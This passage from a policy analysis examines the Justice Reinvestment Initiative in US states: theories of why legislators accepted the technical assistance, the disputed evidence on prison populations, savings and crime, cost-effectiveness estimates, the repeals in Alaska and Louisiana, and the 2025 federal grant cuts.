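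Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff propose that lobbying is mainly a gift of labour. To influence a policy, a legislator has to write bills, negotiate and build coalitions. She cares about several issues, some more than others, but her time and staff are limited. She has to choose, and most of what she would like to do never gets done. A lobbyist who supplies research, drafting and political intelligence on one issue adds to her resources without changing her preferences, so she can do more of what she already wanted to do.

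Suppose a senator's office has 1,000 hours, and she plans to spend 400 on prison reform and 600 on rural schools. An outside group offers her 300 hours of free analysis on prisons. If she keeps her split, prison reform gets 700 hours of work and schools still get 600. She could instead cut her office's time on prison reform to 300 hours, still get 600 hours of work done on it, and spend the extra 100 on schools. The offer would not help a colleague who opposes prison reform and would have spent no time on it.

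JRI fits this description closely. According to Dagan and Teles, none of the leading conservative reformers was an expert on the details of sentencing. The providers gave them a concrete set of policies and did the technical work for free. The theory also fits how states joined the programme, since the leaders who signed the letter were by definition willing. It predicts that free analysis will make reformers in both parties more productive without converting their opponents, which is roughly what happened in Nebraska.

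Hall and Deardorff were writing about Congress, not state legislatures, and about interest groups that choose which legislators to help, whereas state leaders asked for JRI's help. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019), a later model of the same kind, covers cases where policymakers seek help. In it, lobbyists sometimes offer help for strategic reasons and policymakers sometimes act to attract it, depending on which of them is short of resources. An invitation is therefore weaker evidence of trust than it seems, because a legislature with few staff has a reason to invite almost anyone competent who will work for free.

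A subsidy to willing leaders also can't by itself explain a nearly unanimous vote like North Carolina's. Most of the legislators there had not asked for help or sat in the working group, so either they already agreed or something persuaded them.

### Experiments with legislators

The political scientist Adam Zelizer has tested whether information influences legislators. He worked for a couple of years in a Southern state legislature for a caucus, a group of legislators organised around a shared interest. He told the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* that he met about 75 legislators to brief them on bills. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, assigned policy research on pending proposals to legislators at random. Those who did and didn't receive it should therefore have been alike in other respects, so a difference in their support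 for a bill could be attributed to the briefing.

The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, presents the work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. It reports that they take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow them when they change position. If so, a working group needs to convince only the few members whom the others regard as knowledgeable about prisons, rather than teach the whole legislature. That would help explain how North Carolina's bill passed so quickly.

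However, Zelizer's briefings took place in one state and were given by someone who worked for a legislative caucus. He studied legislators' support for particular bills, and supporting a bill early on is much less politically risky than voting for a sentencing change that an opponent can use in the next campaign.

Four other experiments, run in two state legislatures between March 2016 and March 2018, compared messengers. The first took place in a southeastern state where Republicans controlled the government. Legislators were more influenced by a nonpartisan member of the legislative staff than by a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists. This is the best direct support for the providers' explanation, because the messenger's neutrality seems to have made a difference. But the staff member worked for the legislature. An analyst from the CSG Justice Center is close to that position,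 while one from Pew, which had published its own views on long sentences, is further from it.

Whether anyone brings the information to the legislator also seems to matter. In 2008 researchers surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts, and those members were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Yet *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) reports a field experiment which found that most state legislators don't care about learning public opinion, and so have a mistaken idea of it.

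These results conflict, although perhaps not completely, because a legislator may use a fact that someone shows her but make no effort to look for it. If so, that favours JRI's approach of having analysts present findings in person to people who had agreed to attend, over publishing a report and hoping that members read it. Public opinion is a special case, though, because members have an obvious electoral reason to care what their voters think, which they lack for findings such as how long burglars stay in prison.

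In 2021, Max Crowley and colleagues published a randomised trial of a programme that connected congressional offices with researchers on child and family policy. Staff in participating offices came to value research more for understanding issues, and their members' bills used more research evidence. This is encouraging for efforts to help legislators of both parties, since the programme offered help on request and did not campaign for a bill. But many bills never become law, and legislators who cite research may still disagree with the other party about what it means. A Democrat and a Republican could each have used the programme to find better evidence for opposing proposals.

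### What the evidence can separate

The state cases rule out the simplest versions of each explanation. Texas reformed while it expected a surplus and without a formal working group, so neither a budget crisis nor a working group was necessary. Nebraska had the invitation, the working group and the state's own data, but its main bill still failed, so the process wasn't enough.

Open Philanthropy and Pew, which both paid for the work, disagreed about which part mattered. Open Philanthropy chose not to renew its grant to Pew's project when it ended in 2016. *May 2017 Update on Grant to Pew Charitable Trusts* (2017) explains that the funder still thought highly of the technical assistance to states, but that about half of its money had supported Pew's national research, publications and meetings, which it now considered a poorer use of funds. Open Philanthropy based this judgement largely on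 the view of its new programme officer, Chloe Cockburn, and acknowledged that the national work was hard to measure. Pew replied that its partnerships with business, religious, conservative and crime victims' leaders had helped to make the country more receptive to reform than it had been for decades. That reply is closer to Dagan and Teles's account than to the idea that state data and a neutral process persuaded legislators.

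The Bureau of Justice Assistance could have made a better comparison. It could accept only some of the states that applied, so it could have compared those with equally willing states that it turned away or kept waiting. If several were equally ready, it could have chosen at random which went first, much as Zelizer did with legislators. Leaders in both groups would have wanted reform, in the same years and with the same national conservatives publicly supporting it, so the main difference would have been the analysts. Surveying minority-party members before and after would have shown whether they came to trust the figures or merely went along with their leaders. With a few dozen states at most, the test could have detected only a large effect, which is what the providers claimed.

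## What the laws achieved and what the help cost

The evidence on JRI's effects comes from forecasts, before-and-after records and comparisons between states, because nobody tested it by choosing states at random. The providers have a strong record of helping states pass laws, but their record on reducing imprisonment and saving states money is disputed. There is little evidence either way on crime.

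### Laws passed

By the end of 2013, 27 states had passed 29 justice reinvestment bills, according to Open Philanthropy (2014). Pew classed 23 of the bills as comprehensive. The number of states later reached 36. GiveWell noted that in several states the changes came within a year of Pew starting work there, which is quick for a rewrite of criminal law.

Many of the laws also set requirements for how agencies worked. Sabol and Baumann report that 21 of the 28 states in JRI by 2016 required officials to create or use risk assessments, which estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. At least 24 adopted supervision methods backed by research. But some researchers who study these methods worried that agencies were adopting them too quickly. A probation officer who gets a new scoring tool but still spends the day looking for broken rules may send more people to prison. The criminologist Faye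 Taxman and her colleagues argued that JRI should have measured how many people needed treatment and how many got it, instead of counting the methods states had adopted.

### Prison populations

The Urban Institute's main test compared each state's prison population in 2015 with its baseline projection. Harvell and colleagues had at least two years of data after the new law for 18 states, and 15 of those were below their baselines.

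But prison populations rose after reform in nine states. If all nine were among the 18, at least six of the 15 successes had more prisoners than before. Seven states had fewer prisoners than the forecast that assumed they would carry out every reform in full. Either those laws worked better than their designers had hoped, or the forecasts were too high. Sabol and Baumann found no sign that Urban had checked the accuracy of the forecasts, so they gave the result little weight.

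Open Philanthropy looked at this problem more closely before its partner foundation, Good Ventures, gave money to Pew. Pew supplied forecasts for 18 state reforms. On average, prison populations in those states had grown by about 10 percent in the five years before each reform. Pew expected them to grow by another 11 percent without reform and to fall by 1.7 percent with it.

For 15 reforms, actual prison populations ended up reasonably close to the second number, the forecast that included the law. The claimed reduction averaged about 11 percent, but most of it is forecast growth that never happened, so the estimate depends on the first number.

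#### The Arkansas forecast

Open Philanthropy checked one forecast in detail. Forecasters expected Arkansas to have 19,222 prisoners in 2015 without its 2011 law and 16,279 with it. They expected the largest part of the difference to come from parole. The analysts had found that 55 percent of prisoners stayed an average of 6.2 months past the date when the state would normally have paroled them. They assumed the law would reduce these figures to 25 percent and three months. Six months after the bill passed, Pew reported 47 percent and 4.2 months.

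Open Philanthropy thought the assumption was somewhat optimistic but made in good faith. It also found a timing error: the model counted a bed as saved in the year a prisoner arrived rather than the year he left early. This made the law seem to work up to a couple of years sooner than it could.

Arkansas's prison population fell by 8.9 percent between 2011 and 2012, slightly more than forecast. In mid-2013 it rose by about 1,400 in three months, after the state's Board of Corrections changed its policies in response to a murder allegedly committed by a man on parole who had been arrested several times. Even a reasonable forecast of a law's effects can miss an event like that.

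#### Comparing states

Prison growth also stopped in 2007 and 2008 in states that never had the help, so the baselines were probably too high. Open Philanthropy compared each assisted state's population after reform with that of unassisted states over the same years. On average, the assisted states did worse. When it left out California and New York, the assisted states did better by 1.1 percentage points, about a tenth of the 11 percent that Pew's forecasts implied.

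Austin and colleagues had already found that prison populations fell most in the early years in New York, New Jersey, Michigan and California, four states they counted as outside JRI. Sabol and Baumann extended the comparison to 2016 and found small decreases in both participating and non-participating states, with faster declines among the non-participants even without California. The grouping is uncertain, though, because Sabol and Baumann elsewhere list Michigan among the states that entered JRI in 2010 or 2011, so one of the four large declines may belong with the participants.

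Adam Gelb of Pew gave Open Philanthropy several reasons to distrust such comparisons. California was obeying a Supreme Court order, and New York City's police were making fewer felony arrests. Pew also picked states whose prison populations were rising, and without its help those populations might have kept growing while others levelled off. He also thought Pew's national research and meetings had influenced the other states. California, for example, borrowed an idea from Arizona's 2008 project and paid counties for sending fewer probationers to prison. Probation revocations to state prison fell by nearly 6,200 in the first year.

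The objection about New York and California is fair, so the figures without them are more useful. The objection about rising populations is weaker. Open Philanthropy found that prison populations had been growing almost as fast in the unassisted states, and Sabol and Baumann found that in 18 of the 35 participating states the decline began before the state joined. The later laws may still have made the decline steeper, but a baseline showing steady growth was a poor guide for those states.

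In 2018 the Pew Charitable Trusts reported that the total state imprisonment rate had dropped by 11 percent since the reforms began. That total includes states that took no part, so it can't show whether Pew's help caused the drop. Pew may well have influenced those states too, but if its influence reached everywhere, no comparison between states could be evidence that its help didn't work.

#### Looking inside each state

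Another approach is to check whether a state's own trend changed when its law passed. Open Philanthropy graphed 24 states and saw a reasonable case for a change in five or six: Hawaii, Connecticut, North Carolina, Rhode Island, South Carolina and perhaps Nevada. It was too soon to tell for four states, and the other fourteen showed no noticeable change. Open Philanthropy judged the graphs by eye, mostly from yearly figures, and called this a back-of-the-envelope test. Such a test could easily miss the effect of a law that works slowly.

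William Rhodes and colleagues tried a stronger design, called difference-in-differences, in five JRI states. They grouped prisoners by the length of the sentence they served. JRI laws were supposed to keep people convicted of less serious crimes out of prison, so the researchers compared that group with the next most serious one, before and after the law. If admissions fell by 15 percent in the less serious group and by 5 percent in the other, the researchers would attribute the 10-point difference to the law, because a drop in crime or a new governor should have affected both groups.

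In their preliminary results, which Sabol and Baumann describe from an unpublished report, the laws reduced admissions in some of the states but not in others. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the law. It understates the effect if the law also keeps some people in the more serious group out of prison, and it can't easily measure changes to parole, which mattered a great deal in Texas and Arkansas.

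The best study published since Sabol and Baumann's review covers Oregon, whose 2013 law changed sentencing and gave counties substantial state money for programmes to reduce prison use. According to *Oregon Justice Reinvestment Initiative*, one aim was to avoid building a $210 million prison. In *Evaluating Oregon's Justice Reinvestment Act*, Campbell and Labrecque (2024) used ten years of monthly court and corrections records to test whether trends changed after the reforms, and found that both prison use and recidivism fell.

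Monthly data make a change easier to date than yearly data do, and the authors had no stake as providers of the assistance. But this kind of test can't fully separate a law's effect from the effects of other changes in the state at about the same time. Oregon's counties also received money to do the work, so the result may not apply to a state that only shortened sentences.

A smaller study, *Circumventing the Sentencing Grid* (2023), looked at a justice reinvestment programme that encouraged judges to give community sentences to people whose offences would normally mean prison. Participants were 52 percent less likely to go to prison. The effect is large, but officials may accept people into such a programme whom judges would have treated more leniently anyway.

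### Four totals for the savings

The initiative's supporters have published savings totals of $4.6 billion, $1.1 billion, $2.1 billion and $3.2 billion. The totals differ mainly because they measure different things.

| Total | Published | States | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4.6 billion | 2014 | 17 | Savings forecast over the next 5 to 11 years |
| $1.1 billion | 2016 | 28 in JRI, of which 12 reported savings | Savings and averted costs that states reported up to 2016 |
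| At least $2.1 billion | 2021 | 36 | Savings from adult prisons, as states projected them |
| More than $3.2 billion | 2021 | More than 35 | Savings and averted costs added together |

The $4.6 billion figure comes from the Urban Institute's first assessment, *Justice Reinvestment Initiative State Assessment Report* (LaVigne, Bieler and colleagues, 2014). It is the sum of what the 17 states expected to save when they passed their laws. State forecasts ranged from $7.7 million to $875 million. The largest, Arkansas's ten-year forecast, made up almost a fifth of the total, but Arkansas's prison population jumped again in 2013.

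Harvell and colleagues' $1.1 billion is closer to an actual result, although it still includes averted costs and so depends on the baselines. One state reported more than $490 million of it, or over two-fifths. The figure could also be too low because, as they point out, an agency has little reason to identify savings when the legislature may respond by cutting its budget.

The $2.1 billion comes from the review the Pew Charitable Trusts commissioned, which found another $300 million or more from juvenile systems. These are projections too, and they are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Pew's forecasts for Arkansas, Kentucky, Georgia, South Carolina and Hawaii add up to $1.9 billion. With North Carolina's $560 million, the forecasts for just six states exceed the total for all 36. Since Pew wrote "at least", the review may have left out some states or used lower, later estimates.

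A March 2021 CSG Justice Center fact sheet describes the $3.2 billion as "cumulative averted costs and savings". The total combines money that states kept with money they never had to spend, so a legislator can't tell from it how much was available for other uses.

These totals can't be added together, because they cover many of the same states. Sabol and Baumann also say that the estimates generally used the average cost of a prisoner, when the marginal cost is about a fifth of that. If the whole $4.6 billion were operating costs estimated this way, the true figure would be closer to $900 million. But some of it was for prisons that states no longer planned to build, so the correction is probably smaller.

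Pew counted 40 adult and eight juvenile facilities that closed in the states where it worked, which is the best evidence that some of the savings were real. Some of the 40 might have closed anyway, particularly where prison populations had started to fall before the law passed.

### What states reinvested

Harvell and colleagues counted $450 million in investments by 2016. *Justice Reinvestment Initiative Data Snapshot* (Welsh-Loveman and Harvell 2018) raised the total to $557 million. Of that, $364 million came from savings, and legislatures appropriated the other $193 million up front, before any savings had appeared.

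About a third of what the initiative calls reinvestment was new spending. That can be reasonable, because treatment has to exist before judges can send people to it, and a legislature that pays first is taking the forecast seriously. Of the 24 states that passed packages, sixteen invested before any savings arrived, and twelve of those later reinvested savings as well. Another four waited for the savings, and four (Delaware, Missouri, New Hampshire and South Carolina) had reported no investment by 2016. Some of the money might also have gone to the same programmes without a reform, as Texas's budget showed.

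Pew's reviewers put the share of savings that states reinvested at 32 percent, but the share depends heavily on the savings total used. The $557 million reinvested is about half of the $1.1 billion in savings states reported, but only an eighth of the $4.6 billion they had forecast.

Besides supervision and treatment, the money paid for such things as victims' services, drug courts and grants to the police.

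### Crime and recidivism

JRI was meant to let states imprison fewer people without more crime. The Bureau of Justice Assistance asked the Urban Institute to find out which JRI strategies did the most for public safety. The institute's 2016 assessment lists crime and recidivism as core measures but gives no data on them. Sabol and Baumann reviewed the literature in 2019 and found no peer-reviewed study of JRI's effect on public safety.

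They accept that the question is difficult, because each state changed many things at different times and the effects may take years to show. But the earliest states had five or six years of results by then. The researchers could have compared each state with a weighted mix of other states whose crime rates had moved in the same way before the law. Other scholars had already used this technique, called synthetic control, to study a sentencing reform in California.

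The providers sometimes described the results less carefully. The Urban Institute's Nancy LaVigne, who led its assessments, wrote in 2014 that many states had slowed prison growth "without sacrificing public safety". In its title, the Vera Institute of Justice's *New Report Finds that Justice Reinvestment Initiative Helped States Improve Public Safety* (2014) presented this as an improvement in safety.

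Harvell and colleagues cite studies of individual policies by JRI's national partners, which suggest that Kentucky's mandatory supervision after prison contributed to a 30 percent fall in recidivism. Missouri let people on supervision finish early if they followed the rules, which reduced caseloads without affecting public safety. These results are encouraging, but the partners were evaluating policies they had promoted, and a single policy can work even if the package as a whole does not.

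The CSG Justice Center has since offered a broader defence, calculating that crime rates fell by an average of 38 percent and recidivism by 10 percent between 2008 and 2023 in the 44 states that have ever taken part. It acknowledges that these declines are difficult to credit to any single policy.

The Center gives no figures for the six other states, and crime was falling nationally for much of the period. Massachusetts, New Mexico and Tennessee first passed their laws between 2018 and 2021, so the average includes a decade or more in which those states had no JRI law. If a state measures recidivism by counting people who return to prison, and then stops imprisoning them for missed appointments, its rate falls even when nobody behaves differently. The figures do show that no large national rise in crime followed the reforms. That is some reassurance to a legislator who fears one, but it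 does not show that the laws made anyone safer.

Critics on the other side from Austin and colleagues have pointed to the gap. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation's *Study* (2025) argues that states celebrated smaller prison populations without checking what happened to crime. Elizabeth Berger, who wrote the underlying report for this California law and policy group, found mixed results in the states that did measure recidivism. She recommended either strict accountability or an end to the federal grants.

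Austin's group wanted far fewer people in prison, and Berger's group doubts that having fewer prisoners is a success in itself, but both agree that the initiative measured its own results badly. Campbell and Labrecque's finding on recidivism is now the main peer-reviewed evidence in the initiative's favour, but it covers only Oregon.

### What the help cost

According to Pew's review, the funding was $90 million from Pew and $132 million from the federal government. The $222 million total averages about $6 million for each of the 36 states.

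That overstates the cost of advising a working group. The money also paid for national research, Pew's work with conservative and business allies, juvenile justice reforms in eight states, and help carrying out the laws. In 2014 Open Philanthropy estimated that Pew and the Bureau of Justice Assistance had spent at most $25 million on the policy development phase in 27 states, or about $925,000 per state. The data analysis and working group alone would probably cost a legislature closer to that amount.

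Estimates of the federal total also vary by source and date. Sabol and Baumann estimate that the Bureau had invested more than $160 million by 2017. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation puts the total at about $380 million by 2025, including $32 million for that fiscal year. Most of that growth came after the best-known laws passed.

The cost also includes the states' own spending. If they spent $193 million up front on top of the $222 million in help, the total is about $415 million, or roughly a sixth of the $2.4 billion in adult and juvenile savings they projected, according to Pew's review. The initiative would then pay for itself if about a sixth of those savings were real and due to the reforms. The figures don't all cover the same states, so this is only a rough estimate.

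### The $3 million from Good Ventures

Good Ventures gave Pew's project $3 million over two years in July 2014, less than a quarter of the project's budget. Open Philanthropy, which Good Ventures ran with GiveWell, published the reasoning behind the grant. Under the grant agreement, the funders needed Pew's approval to publish comments on any bill that Pew was still working on.

They thought Pew was among the most effective organisations in the field and liked its aim of uniting liberals and conservatives. They also wanted to learn how charities change policy, which was new to them. They gave a lot of weight to the interviews with officials from Georgia and Arkansas.

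Their value-for-money estimate started from the 780,000 prisoners the 27 states held at their peak in 2010. An 11 percent reduction is 85,800 people, so reforms that lasted ten years would prevent 858,000 years of imprisonment. Dividing the $25 million by that gives about $29 per year of imprisonment prevented. The estimate assumed that the forecasts were right and that none of the reforms would have happened without the help. Open Philanthropy warned that neither assumption was certain and concluded that the data were consistent with both a large effect and a very small one.

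Open Philanthropy also worried that later states might achieve less, because Pew had started with the most willing ones, and that gains could disappear after one notorious crime, as Arkansas's experience suggested. It had not looked closely at crime rates, or at whether some prisoners had merely moved to county jails.

In a 2017 update, with more evidence, Open Philanthropy estimated that its grant had increased the impact of reforms by about 10 percent in five states where Pew would have worked anyway. That equals half of one state's reform. About half of the grant, $1.5 million, went to state work, so the implied cost of a whole reform was $3 million, more than three times the earlier estimate. The five states also had smaller prison systems, averaging 13,000 prisoners instead of 29,000, though their laws were stronger, with a projected reduction of 16 percent instead of 11. Together, these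 changes made the state work look about five times less cost-effective, at around $145 for each year of imprisonment prevented.

Pew objected that the calculation left out other states where Pew had worked during the grant. The 10 percent was also an informed guess that Pew and the funder had agreed on, and the result changes in proportion to it.

Even on the worse estimate, the technical assistance cost little compared with prison. If the real reduction was a tenth of the forecast, as the comparison without California and New York suggests, the assistance cost about $1,450 for each year of imprisonment prevented. Pew put the average cost of holding a prisoner at almost $29,000 a year in 2008. Taking the marginal cost as a fifth of that gives nearly $6,000. The assistance could therefore be worth paying for even if the providers had overstated its effect tenfold. But this comparison leaves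 out what states spent on treatment and supervision, and any crimes committed by people who would otherwise have been in prison.

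## What happens after the bill passes and when funders leave

When Open Philanthropy estimated the cost of preventing a year of imprisonment, it assumed that each reform would last ten years. Alaska repealed most of its law after three years, and Louisiana dropped its new release rules after less than seven. The federal programme that helped states carry out these laws has lost much of its funding since 2025.

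### Carrying out the law

A sentencing law takes effect on a fixed date, but the services that should go with it take longer to set up. Agencies have to train probation officers, choose risk assessments and find treatment providers with room for more people. In Phase II, JRI providers helped agencies plan this work and decide which figures to use to judge whether the law was working.

The state could also receive up to $500,000. According to *DOJ Funding Update* (Solomon and Pearl, 2025), this money was part of the providers' own federal grants, and the providers passed it on to the states. Under President Biden, Amy Solomon headed the Office of Justice Programs, the part of the Justice Department that contains the Bureau of Justice Assistance.

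Half a million dollars is enough for training, software and some extra staff time. If a probation officer costs $80,000 a year, that sum would employ six for one year. Alabama, where officers supervised nearly 200 people each, hired more than 100 new officers after its 2015 law. At the same assumed cost, they would require over $8 million a year. The legislature therefore has to pay for most of the work and keep paying after the provider leaves.

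The delay also matters politically. Maryland passed its law in 2016 but took until 2019 to cut the wait for drug treatment from 167 days to about 10. In the meantime, a state has shorter prison sentences and few results to show for them. Pew's review advised reformers to prepare for attacks during this period.

Suppose a state releases 2,000 prisoners two months early, and that 30 percent of people leaving its prisons are normally arrested again within a year. Police will arrest about 600 of the 2,000, and would have arrested nearly as many if the state had released them on time. The law is responsible only for crimes committed during the extra two months. But a newspaper can name each of the 600, and can't identify the people who stayed out of trouble because they got a place in treatment. A state that published its normal rearrest rate beforehand can at least compare the 600 with that rate.

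Many states also set up an oversight body of legislators, judges and agency heads that takes over from the temporary working group, receives yearly figures and suggests corrections to the law. Alaska and Louisiana both published regular figures on their reforms, so monitoring alone can't protect a law.

### Alaska, 2016 to 2019

Alaska's legislature created a Criminal Justice Commission in 2014, and Pew's analysts worked with it in 2015. The commission found that the prison population had grown by 27 percent in a decade, almost three times as fast as the number of residents. It expected further growth to cost at least $169 million by 2024. Senator John Coghill, a Republican, sponsored the resulting bill, Senate Bill 91, which passed with votes from both parties. Governor Bill Walker, an independent, signed it in July 2016.

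The law reduced possession of most drugs to a misdemeanour, ended prison terms for most people convicted for the first time of the lowest class of felony, and limited jail for technical violations to a few days. It also tied pretrial release to a risk score. The state planned to spend nearly $100 million over six years on treatment, pretrial supervision and victims' services. But many of the lighter penalties took effect in July 2016, and the new pretrial supervision system did not start until January 2018.

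Alaska runs its jails and prisons as one system, so federal prison counts include both. The counts were about 5,300 people at the end of 2015, about 4,400 a year later, and roughly the same in 2018. The law can't be credited with all of this large drop, because the number had already fallen by several hundred during 2015. The forecast of steady growth was already wrong when legislators voted on the bill.

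But FBI figures show that property crime per resident rose by almost a fifth between 2015 and 2016, rose again in 2017, and fell in 2018. Violent crime rose in all three years. Police officers, shopkeepers and many residents blamed the law, saying that thieves faced no real consequences and were released within hours.

The law's defenders answered that it had been in force for only half of 2016. Alaska was also in a recession after oil prices collapsed, opioid addiction was spreading, and the state had cut prosecutors and troopers. They wanted time for the treatment money to work. A shoplifter who knows he won't go to jail may well steal more, but the timing makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from that.

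The legislature first tried to fix the law. In November 2017 it let judges send first-time, low-level felons to prison again, and in 2018 it gave them back some discretion over release before trial. That year Mike Dunleavy, a Republican former state senator, campaigned for governor on repeal and won. House Bill 49 passed by wide margins in a special session in May 2019, and Dunleavy signed it on July 8. The bill restored longer sentences and made the risk score one factor for judges to consider, but it left the pretrial supervision office in place.

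Evidence played a part in the repeal but could not settle the argument. Legislators had rising crime figures, testimony from constituents and the commission's data. They also knew that repeal would require more prison beds, three years after the state had closed a prison to save money. Nobody had a study that separated the law's effect from the recession's, and three years was too short to produce a convincing one. Legislators could reasonably have been unsure when they voted in 2019, but most voters who contacted them had made up their minds.

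Coghill lost the 2020 Republican primary by 14 votes. Almost anything could explain such a small margin, but other Republicans considering a similar bill would have noticed his loss.

### Louisiana, 2017 to 2024

Louisiana had the highest imprisonment rate in the country when its task force began work in 2016. In March 2017, with Pew's help, the task force proposed lighter penalties for drug and property offences and earlier chances of release for some people serving long sentences for violent crimes. The district attorneys objected, and the final agreement left out most of the changes for violent crimes. Ten bills passed with support from both parties, and Governor John Bel Edwards, a Democrat, signed them on June 15, 2017.

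The laws shortened many sentences for nonviolent crimes and let prisoners earn release sooner by behaving well and completing programmes. Officials expected the prison population to fall by 10 percent over ten years and the state to save $262 million and reinvest 70 percent of it. When the new release rules took effect on November 1, about 1,900 people left prison at once, most of whom were due out within months anyway.

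Louisiana's savings were easier to see than those of most states. About half its prisoners live in local jails, and the state pays sheriffs a daily fee for each one, then $24.39. Each reduction of one prisoner in a local jail therefore starts saving the state about $8,900 a year immediately, without closing any facilities. The corrections department reported savings of $12.2 million in the first year, twice what it had expected. That equals about 1,370 fewer people in local jails for a full year, which is plausible given the number released.

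Federal counts show that the prison population fell from about 35,700 at the end of 2016 to about 31,600 at the end of 2019. It fell much further in 2020, when courts closed during the pandemic, and stood at about 27,300 at the end of 2022. The decline began several years before the 2017 laws, so the laws account for only part of it.

Louisiana's violent crime rate was slightly lower in 2018 and 2019 than in 2017. It rose sharply in 2020, when murders rose almost 30 percent nationwide, including in states that had not changed their sentencing laws. In 2022 New Orleans had one of the highest murder rates of any large US city. Murders there fell about a quarter in 2023, while the 2017 rules were still in force.

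The attacks had started in early 2018, only months after the November releases, when Jeff Landry, the state's Republican attorney general, and US Senator John Kennedy publicly condemned the reforms. They pointed to people arrested for serious crimes after their early release. Landry ran for governor in 2023 on a tough-on-crime platform and won. He took office in January 2024 and called a special session on crime, which ran from February 19 to 29.

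Republicans held more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers, and they passed the main bills over the opposition of most Democrats. One abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime on or after August 1, 2024. Another required prisoners to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences, whereas many people convicted of nonviolent crimes had been able to leave after 35 percent. A third toughened the response to probation and parole violations. The legislature left many of the shorter sentences from 2017 in place, but someone who might have served three and a half years of a ten-year sentence must now serve at least eight and a half.

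Debbie Villio, the Republican representative who sponsored these bills, argued for what supporters call truth in sentencing, the principle that a victim who hears a judge announce ten years should be able to expect the prisoner to serve close to ten years. This argument doesn't depend on crime rates, and a forecast of prison beds can't refute it. Opponents said that prisoners with little to gain from good behaviour would be harder to manage and would have less reason to join treatment or training, and that the state could not afford the result.

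The legislature had weaker evidence in 2024 than in 2017. The task force had spent most of a year on the state's records, while the special session lasted eleven days. Legislators heard accounts of individual crimes and general warnings about cost, but had no agreed forecast of how many prisoners the bills would add. James Austin, a critic who co-wrote *Ending Mass Incarceration*, estimated that the changes could nearly double the prison population within six years. His estimate needs the same caution as the providers' baselines, since he was a long-standing opponent of lengthy sentences and the estimate is based on judges and prosecutors not adjusting. They may well adjust, because a judge who used to impose ten years, expecting the person to serve four, can now impose five.

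The 2017 agreement did not protect the reform from its critics, even though it excluded most violent crimes to win over prosecutors. Many legislators who voted in 2024 had not taken part in the agreement. Louisiana limits legislators to three consecutive terms in each chamber, so members who had learned the subject regularly left.

### South Carolina's longer-lived law

South Carolina passed its law in 2010 and has kept most of it. A commission led by Democratic senator Gerald Malloy developed the proposals, and a Republican legislature and governor enacted them. The law reduced penalties for some drug and property crimes and put more people under supervision when they left prison. It also added about two dozen offences to the state's list of violent crimes, so legislators could defend it as both tougher on crime and cheaper.

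The state's prison population fell from about 23,600 at the end of 2010 to about 18,600 at the end of 2019, and the state closed several prisons. A committee of legislators and others receives yearly reports on how many people the state returns to prison from supervision and how much money it has saved. An opponent who wants to restore the old rules has to explain where the state would find the prison space.

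The yearly reports probably helped, but luck may have mattered more. Crime in South Carolina fell for several years after 2010, as it did nationally, so nobody there had to defend an unproven law during a crime wave. In Alaska, crime rose in the first six months of its own law. By the time murders rose in 2020, South Carolina's law was ten years old and few people thought of it as an experiment. One state's experience isn't enough to tell which of these reasons mattered most.

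Other states, too, have passed reforms as well as reversals. The Vera Institute of Justice's *State-Level Criminal Justice Progress in 2026* counts 425 reform laws that legislatures in 45 states and Washington, DC, passed that year, and it singles out Oklahoma among the Republican-led states. It also describes significant rollbacks. Vera campaigns for reform and chose what to count, and one law on parole can affect more people than fifty minor ones, so the total is weak evidence of the overall direction of policy.

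### Pew's departure

Pew began winding down its work on adult prisons in 2017 and ended it in March 2020. Foundations often expect projects to end, and Pew had reason to think this one had succeeded, since by 2018 it counted 35 states that had changed their policies. But Louisiana's savings forecast ran until 2027, so more than two-thirds of the forecast period remained when Pew left.

Congress could replace Pew's share of the Phase I costs, but federal grants could not pay for the conservative advocates and public relations firms, which were the greater loss. After March 2020, a state could still get free analysts but had to find its own advocates to defend its reforms. Louisiana's legislators repealed the release rules in 2024.

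Under President Trump, the Justice Department also tried to stop funding JRI, including nothing for it in its budget requests for fiscal 2019 and 2020. Congress funded the programme anyway in both years. JRI had support on the appropriations committees, but it depended on them every year because the bills that would have given it its own grant programme had never passed.

### April 22, 2025

In Trump's second term, the department cut spending faster by ending grants it had already awarded. Solomon and Pearl count 373 Office of Justice Programs grants that the administration ended in April 2025. They were worth about $820 million when first awarded, and about $500 million of that remained unspent. The department ended five grants to the Vera Institute early in the month and another 365 awards on April 22.

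The Justice Department told grantees in the notices that their work "no longer effectuates Department priorities". That wording comes from a regulation that the White House budget office revised in 2020. Solomon and Pearl found no precedent for using the regulation to withdraw money without cause from so many Justice Department grantees. The Department ended the grants to the providers that ran JRI, along with the money for states' Phase II work, so states that had already passed their laws could no longer count on that money.

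The Department of Justice explained the terminations in a letter of May 9 to Senator Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee. It said its staff had reviewed more than 5,800 competitive grants and ended those that did not advance its priorities, which included supporting police operations, fighting violent crime and protecting children. According to the department, 93 percent of the terminations affected non-governmental organisations rather than states or local governments. It promised to pay for work already done, hear appeals made within 30 days, and spend the remaining money on new grants.

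A new administration is entitled to its own priorities, and most of the programmes it reviewed kept their grants. But the 93 percent figure doesn't show what happened in JRI. A grant to the CSG Justice Center counts as a grant to a non-governmental organisation, even if the money pays for analysts who work for a state's governor and legislature or goes directly to a state agency. Solomon and Pearl found that the deepest cuts fell on organisations that provide training and technical assistance. They also found that about 60 percent of the terminated grants did not mention diversity, race, gender or related terms in their descriptions, so the administration's objections to programmes on those subjects can't explain most of the cuts.

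Solomon had just left the office whose dismantling she criticised, so she had an interest in defending its work. But her counts come from the department's own list of terminated grants, and the letter to Grassley does not dispute the basic facts.

The providers' conservative allies spoke up but could not stop the cuts. Cam Ward, a former Republican legislator in Alabama who later ran the state's parole agency and now chairs the CSG Justice Center's advisory board, warned that states could lose momentum without the grants. Marshall Clement of the Center pointed out that in 2018 Trump had reauthorised the Second Chance Act, the law behind many of the cancelled programmes. The Center told state leaders that it was trying to get the support restored and could still help them, but it no longer promised that the help would be free, as it had been for two decades.

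The Center's resident analysts kept their federal funding, perhaps because help with an agency's own records is easier to present as efficient government than a working group on sentencing is.

### The programme that replaced it

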